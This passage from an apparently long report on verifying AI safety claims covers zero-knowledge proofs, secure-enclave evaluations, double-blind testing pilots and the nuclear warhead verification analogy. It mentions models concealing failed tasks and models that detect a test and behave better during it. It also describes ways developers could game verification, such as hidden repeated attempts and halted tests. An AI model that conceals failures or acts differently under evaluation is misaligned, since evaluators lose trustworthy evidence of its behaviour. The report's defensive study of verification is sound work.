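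Garrity looked again about three months later and reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, and that the opening dates it gave weren't the days the entries had actually opened. The ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed and 245 entries as withdrawn, while Anthropic claimed 421 fixed flaws on its summary page. In November Anthropic lowered three of its published totals after finding that many of the reports were duplicates.

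By Anthropic's count, maintainers had fixed 629 of the vulnerabilities by November, and a fix from an independent maintainer is much better evidence of a real flaw than a hash is. But the delays are still a reason for someone other than the developer to run a register of safety forecasts. When Anthropic opens a vulnerability report late, it mostly delays the proof of its own success, whereas a developer that opened its forecasts late might be hiding its failures.

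## Can cryptography and secure hardware replace trust in a reviewer?

A sealed forecast prevents a developer from changing its prediction later, but someone still has to find out what happened. That has usually meant trusting a reviewer to run the test properly and report the result honestly. Two technologies could do part of the reviewer's job. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer prove that a calculation gave a certain result while keeping some of its inputs secret. A *secure enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a computer that signs a statement of which program it ran on which data. Either could show that a developer ran a test as described, but not whether the test was a good one.

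### Proving a score without showing the model

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s. Such a proof shows that a claim is valid and reveals nothing else (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015).

In a standard example, a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks her whether he did. She can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right ten times in a row is less than one in a thousand. The friend becomes convinced that the colours differ but never learns which ball is which.

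To prove that a computation was done correctly, the developer writes every step as an equation, so that all the equations hold only if every step is correct. It commits to the numbers in them, much as it would commit to a forecast with a hash, and then answers checks at random points. The mathematics spreads any error so widely that a random check will almost certainly expose it. Modern systems pack the whole exchange into one file that anyone can check later.

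*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied this to tests of AI models. The developer first publishes a hash of the model's weights. It then runs the model on the test and produces, for each answer, a proof that a model with those weights gives that answer to that question. It can publish all the proofs together, which reveals the answers, or add a further proof that reveals only the overall score. Outsiders can check the result without seeing the weights, though they learn roughly what kind of model it is.

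The method was far too slow for real language models. South and colleagues tested it on a small one with 250,000 parameters (weights). One proof, covering a single *token* (a word or part of a word), took 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte file. At that speed, proving a 1,000-token answer would take 32 days, unless the developer worked on many tokens in parallel.

### How far are proofs from frontier models?

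Proofs have become much faster since then. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) presents a system that handles models with 32 billion parameters and describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that handles 400 billion.

| System | Parameters | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
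|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds per inference | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, according to Solberg | 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens per second, in batches | Yes |

The systems ran on different hardware and proved somewhat different things, so the times are only a rough guide. Progress is also uneven. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving a 16-token run of the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, took 104 seconds without a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs AI models.

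Proving a run with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. If each of the 1,950 runs in the sample audit of the concealment milestone were that short, proving them all would take about 50 hours on one GPU and cost about $125. Cost is therefore no longer the main obstacle for an open model of this size, but several other obstacles remain for a closed frontier model.

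FlashProve is limited in both model size and text length. Frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters, according to a technical report from Google and its partners, while FlashProve's largest reported model has 400 billion. FlashProve works on stretches of 1,024 tokens, but an AI agent can read and write hundreds of thousands of tokens on one task. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only the single token that should follow the stretch. Sable can prove up to 16,384 tokens at once but doesn't hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak them.

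A less obvious problem is that these systems prove facts about a copy of the model. Developers normally run models with rounded decimal numbers, and the results can vary slightly with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. Exact proofs need whole numbers, so the developer has to convert the model first. In one test, Solberg's copy of a 32-billion-parameter model matched the original's next token at only 86.3% of positions. The copy scored 81.8% on general knowledge questions, close to the original's 83.2%. But in a long task, one different token can change what the copy does afterward, so a proof that the copy concealed 0.8% of the time wouldn't establish the original's rate. The developer could avoid this problem by giving customers the copy, as Solberg intends.

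*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proposes checking random samples of the original model's calculations, allowing for rounding. At the default setting, a developer could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Stricter limits make proofs take longer. The preprint has a single author, and others have had little time to scrutinise it. The 2026 paper that timed zkLLM also proposes a check that takes milliseconds but examines only some of the numbers inside the model. Checks like these would probably catch a developer that switched to a much cheaper model, but might miss a subtle change.

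The milestone also depends on the programs agents run and the tools they use, so a full proof would have to cover those as well as the model's own arithmetic. South and colleagues note that this makes even a simple coding test much harder to prove privately. If people grade the transcripts, no proof can cover their judgement.

Proofs could one day cover training too, including claims like the effective-compute estimate that METR could not confirm. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang say that enforcing rules based on training compute now relies on developers' self-reports. They disagree with other governance analyses that consider zero-knowledge proofs impractical at frontier scale.

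### Hardware that vouches for a test

Enclaves are much faster because they run the model almost normally. A chip manufacturer builds secret keys into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signatures. The chip encrypts whatever the enclave holds in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. When a program loads, the chip signs a hash of it, which is a kind of attestation. Outsiders compare this hash with that of a program they have already inspected, and send their secrets only if the two match.

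*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run safety tests in enclaves. The developer sends its encrypted model to the enclave, and the auditor sends its encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with hashes of the model, the test program and the test data. Customers can later use the model in another enclave, which confirms that it is running the model that received that score before it answers.

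They built a prototype with Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which they had to compress to fit in the enclave. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The compressed model in the enclave gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases, compared with 2.6% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. But its accuracy on general knowledge questions was 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. An auditor using this prototype would therefore learn more about the compressed model than about the original.

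The prototype was also slow, producing 1.84 tokens per second against 202 on the GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU price of $0.12. Most of the extra cost came from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU, which the paper's introduction says is 21.7 times as expensive even without an enclave. The enclave then roughly doubled the price. Newer Nvidia GPUs have their own enclaves, which Nvidia says slow them by less than 5%.

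### Testing a model that neither side reveals

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried this kind of enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. The aim was to let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The pilot used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models and five rows from a biology dataset in place of the institute's private tests. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes, of which moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds. The participants spent most of the rest preparing and approving the computation.

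In the first test with real secrets, outside evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the test in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, an auditing research institute, used unpublished prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons, covering subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's answers.

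An evaluator who sends test tasks to a developer's ordinary service has to trust the developer not to train on them. If the tasks stay secret, the evaluator can reuse them on the next model. The technical report shows that a test with secret tasks is possible, but it doesn't give Gemini's scores, so readers can't learn from it how safe Gemini is.

The protection was also weaker than "double-blind" suggests. Each side may need to hide code as well as data, and hidden code could copy the other side's secrets and send them out. OpenMined's solution restricts hidden code to an approved list of functions, none of which can send anything out of the enclave. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewriting Google's software to meet this rule would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore accepted that it couldn't inspect all of the code. Google's own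 services also signed and verified the attestation.

Enclaves normally protect their users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer being tested. The arrangement probably protected well against test prompts accidentally leaking into training data, but much less well against a developer determined to cheat. There is no sign that Google tried to cheat. An evaluator could get stronger protection by using a cloud company with no stake in the result.

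The pilot used a single GPU, and larger models will need many enclaves working together. However, Trask and colleagues think legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck, rather than computing speed.

Enclaves could also help with tests that need a model's weights or activations, which developers rarely share. The verifier would submit a program, the developer would approve it, and the enclave would run it and release only the agreed results. This suits standard tests better than open-ended investigation, where a verifier may want to try many ideas quickly but would need approval for each.

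### What each method would prove about the milestone

For the concealment milestone, the two methods would answer some of an outsider's questions and leave others open.

| Question | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model with this hash produce these results? | Yes, but probably for a whole-number copy | Yes, if the chip and the software are sound |
| Did the January and June tests use the same tasks? | Yes, if both proofs include a hash of the tasks | Yes, if both attestations include it |
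| Did the developer see the tasks? | Yes, because it has to run them to make the proof | Not through this test |
| Did every run in the test count? | Yes, if the proof covers the total | Yes, if the approved program counts them all |
| Did the grader recognise concealment? | No answer; at most, the grading program ran as written | No answer; at most, the grading program ran as written |
| Did the developer discard earlier attempts? | No answer | No answer, unless a public log records every start |
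| Do customers get the tested model? | Only with further proofs of the answers they receive | Only if their answers also come from an enclave |
| Does the test predict honesty in real use? | No answer | No answer |

South and colleagues concede that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A model that detects a test can still behave better during it, and an enclave would attest to the misleading score.

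Unreported attempts are a more practical problem. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one frontier developer privately tested 27 versions of its model on a public ranking and published the best score. If the hypothetical developer did the same with its concealment test, it could publish a valid proof for a version that passed by luck, and the proof would not reveal the other 26.

With an enclave, a public log could record every test before it starts, and outsiders could count any test that never finished as a failure. Counting unfinished tests matters because in OpenMined's design, the enclave's host can switch it off, so a developer acting as host might stop a test that was going badly. The evaluator should also keep the tasks secret from the developer, which could otherwise rehearse them on its own computers before the official test.

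A proof can be almost perfectly reliable and still do little for an outsider's confidence in a claim. Solberg calculates that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a false proof would pass about once in 10³¹ attempts. But suppose only a quarter of the false announcements in the earlier example misreported what the model did on the test. Even if proofs eliminated all of those, a developer that had missed the milestone would still announce success 60% of the time, down from 80%. An announcement would then raise an outsider's belief from 60% to 71%, compared with 65% without proofs. The remaining false claims would involve easy tests, poor graders and hidden attempts, and catching them would still require a verifier with access and good judgement.

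### Can outsiders trust the chip?

An enclave's guarantees depend on its manufacturer. If the secret numbers in the chips leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, someone could forge an attestation. Researchers have also published attacks on several kinds of enclave, some of them using physical access to the machine. Manufacturers can fix some of the flaws, and verifiers can reject chips that run the old software. But a developer that hosts the enclave in its own building has the time and physical access to attack it, so a neutral host would be safer.

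Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from different manufacturers. Suppose an attacker has an independent 5% chance of breaking each of three kinds. If an outsider requires all three attestations to agree, the attacker would have to break all three enclaves to forge the result, and the chance of that is about 1 in 8,000. But the model and the test are now inside all three enclaves, and breaking any one could expose them. The chance that at least one is broken is about 14%, so a developer may reasonably prefer to use only one.

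Somebody also has to read the program that runs in the enclave, because a hash identifies the program but doesn't show whether it does what its users expect. Publishing the source code makes this easier. If outsiders can also rebuild the program exactly and compare its hash with the enclave's, a single honest expert can reveal that the enclave is running something else. Google's pilot didn't fully allow this check, because outsiders couldn't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in a chip manufacturer, but someone still has to check the software that verifies the proof.

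### What can AI learn from nuclear inspectors?

Nuclear inspectors face a similar conflict between secrecy and proof. A country that agrees to dismantle warheads has to show inspectors that the warheads are genuine without revealing how they work. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Inspectors would compare each warhead with a *reference item*, a warhead they already accept as genuine, by firing neutrons through both and counting how many reach detectors on the other side.

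These counts would reveal the design, so the host country secretly loads each detector with a starting count. If 3,200 neutrons would get through the reference item at one point, and the agreed total is 5,000, the host loads that detector with 1,800. A genuine warhead brings every detector to 5,000, apart from random variation, so the inspectors see a blank picture and learn only that the items match. A fake leaves visible differences in the picture.

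The host could try to cheat by loading one set of detectors to suit a fake. But the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the reference item and which goes behind the item they are testing. Half the time, they would put the dishonest set behind the reference item, and it wouldn't produce a blank picture. Each round makes the inspectors more confident, as each question does for the colour-blind friend. Glaser and Goldston (2015) give their confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five.

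The 2014 results came from computer simulations. A later experiment showed that the method could compare real objects without revealing sensitive information about them, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

Earlier schemes relied on an "information barrier", a device that measures the secret but shows inspectors only the verdict. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that these devices complicate inspections and are difficult to certify. An enclave is a kind of information barrier, since it holds both sides' secrets and both must trust it to release only the result. The warhead method requires less of this trust because the detectors never record the secret on its own. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, an American Physical Society newsletter article,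 argues that countries should develop the inspection equipment together, so that each knows what the equipment is supposed to do. AI developers and evaluators could do the same with the software for their enclaves.

The inspectors need so little information because they are only checking whether two objects are the same. They also have to believe that the reference item is genuine, perhaps because they picked it themselves from a deployed missile. There is no AI model that experts agree is safe and that could serve as a reference. Even if there were, an exact match would only show that the "new" model was the old one. A developer claiming progress needs to show that its model has improved, and a more capable model may need to be more reliable than its predecessor to be equally safe.

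Matching works for checking whether customers are getting the model a verifier tested, because the tested weights can serve as the reference item. To check whether the model is safe, verifiers have to compare it with a standard that people wrote, such as concealing a failed task in fewer than 1% of runs. People can reasonably disagree about whether the standard is good enough.
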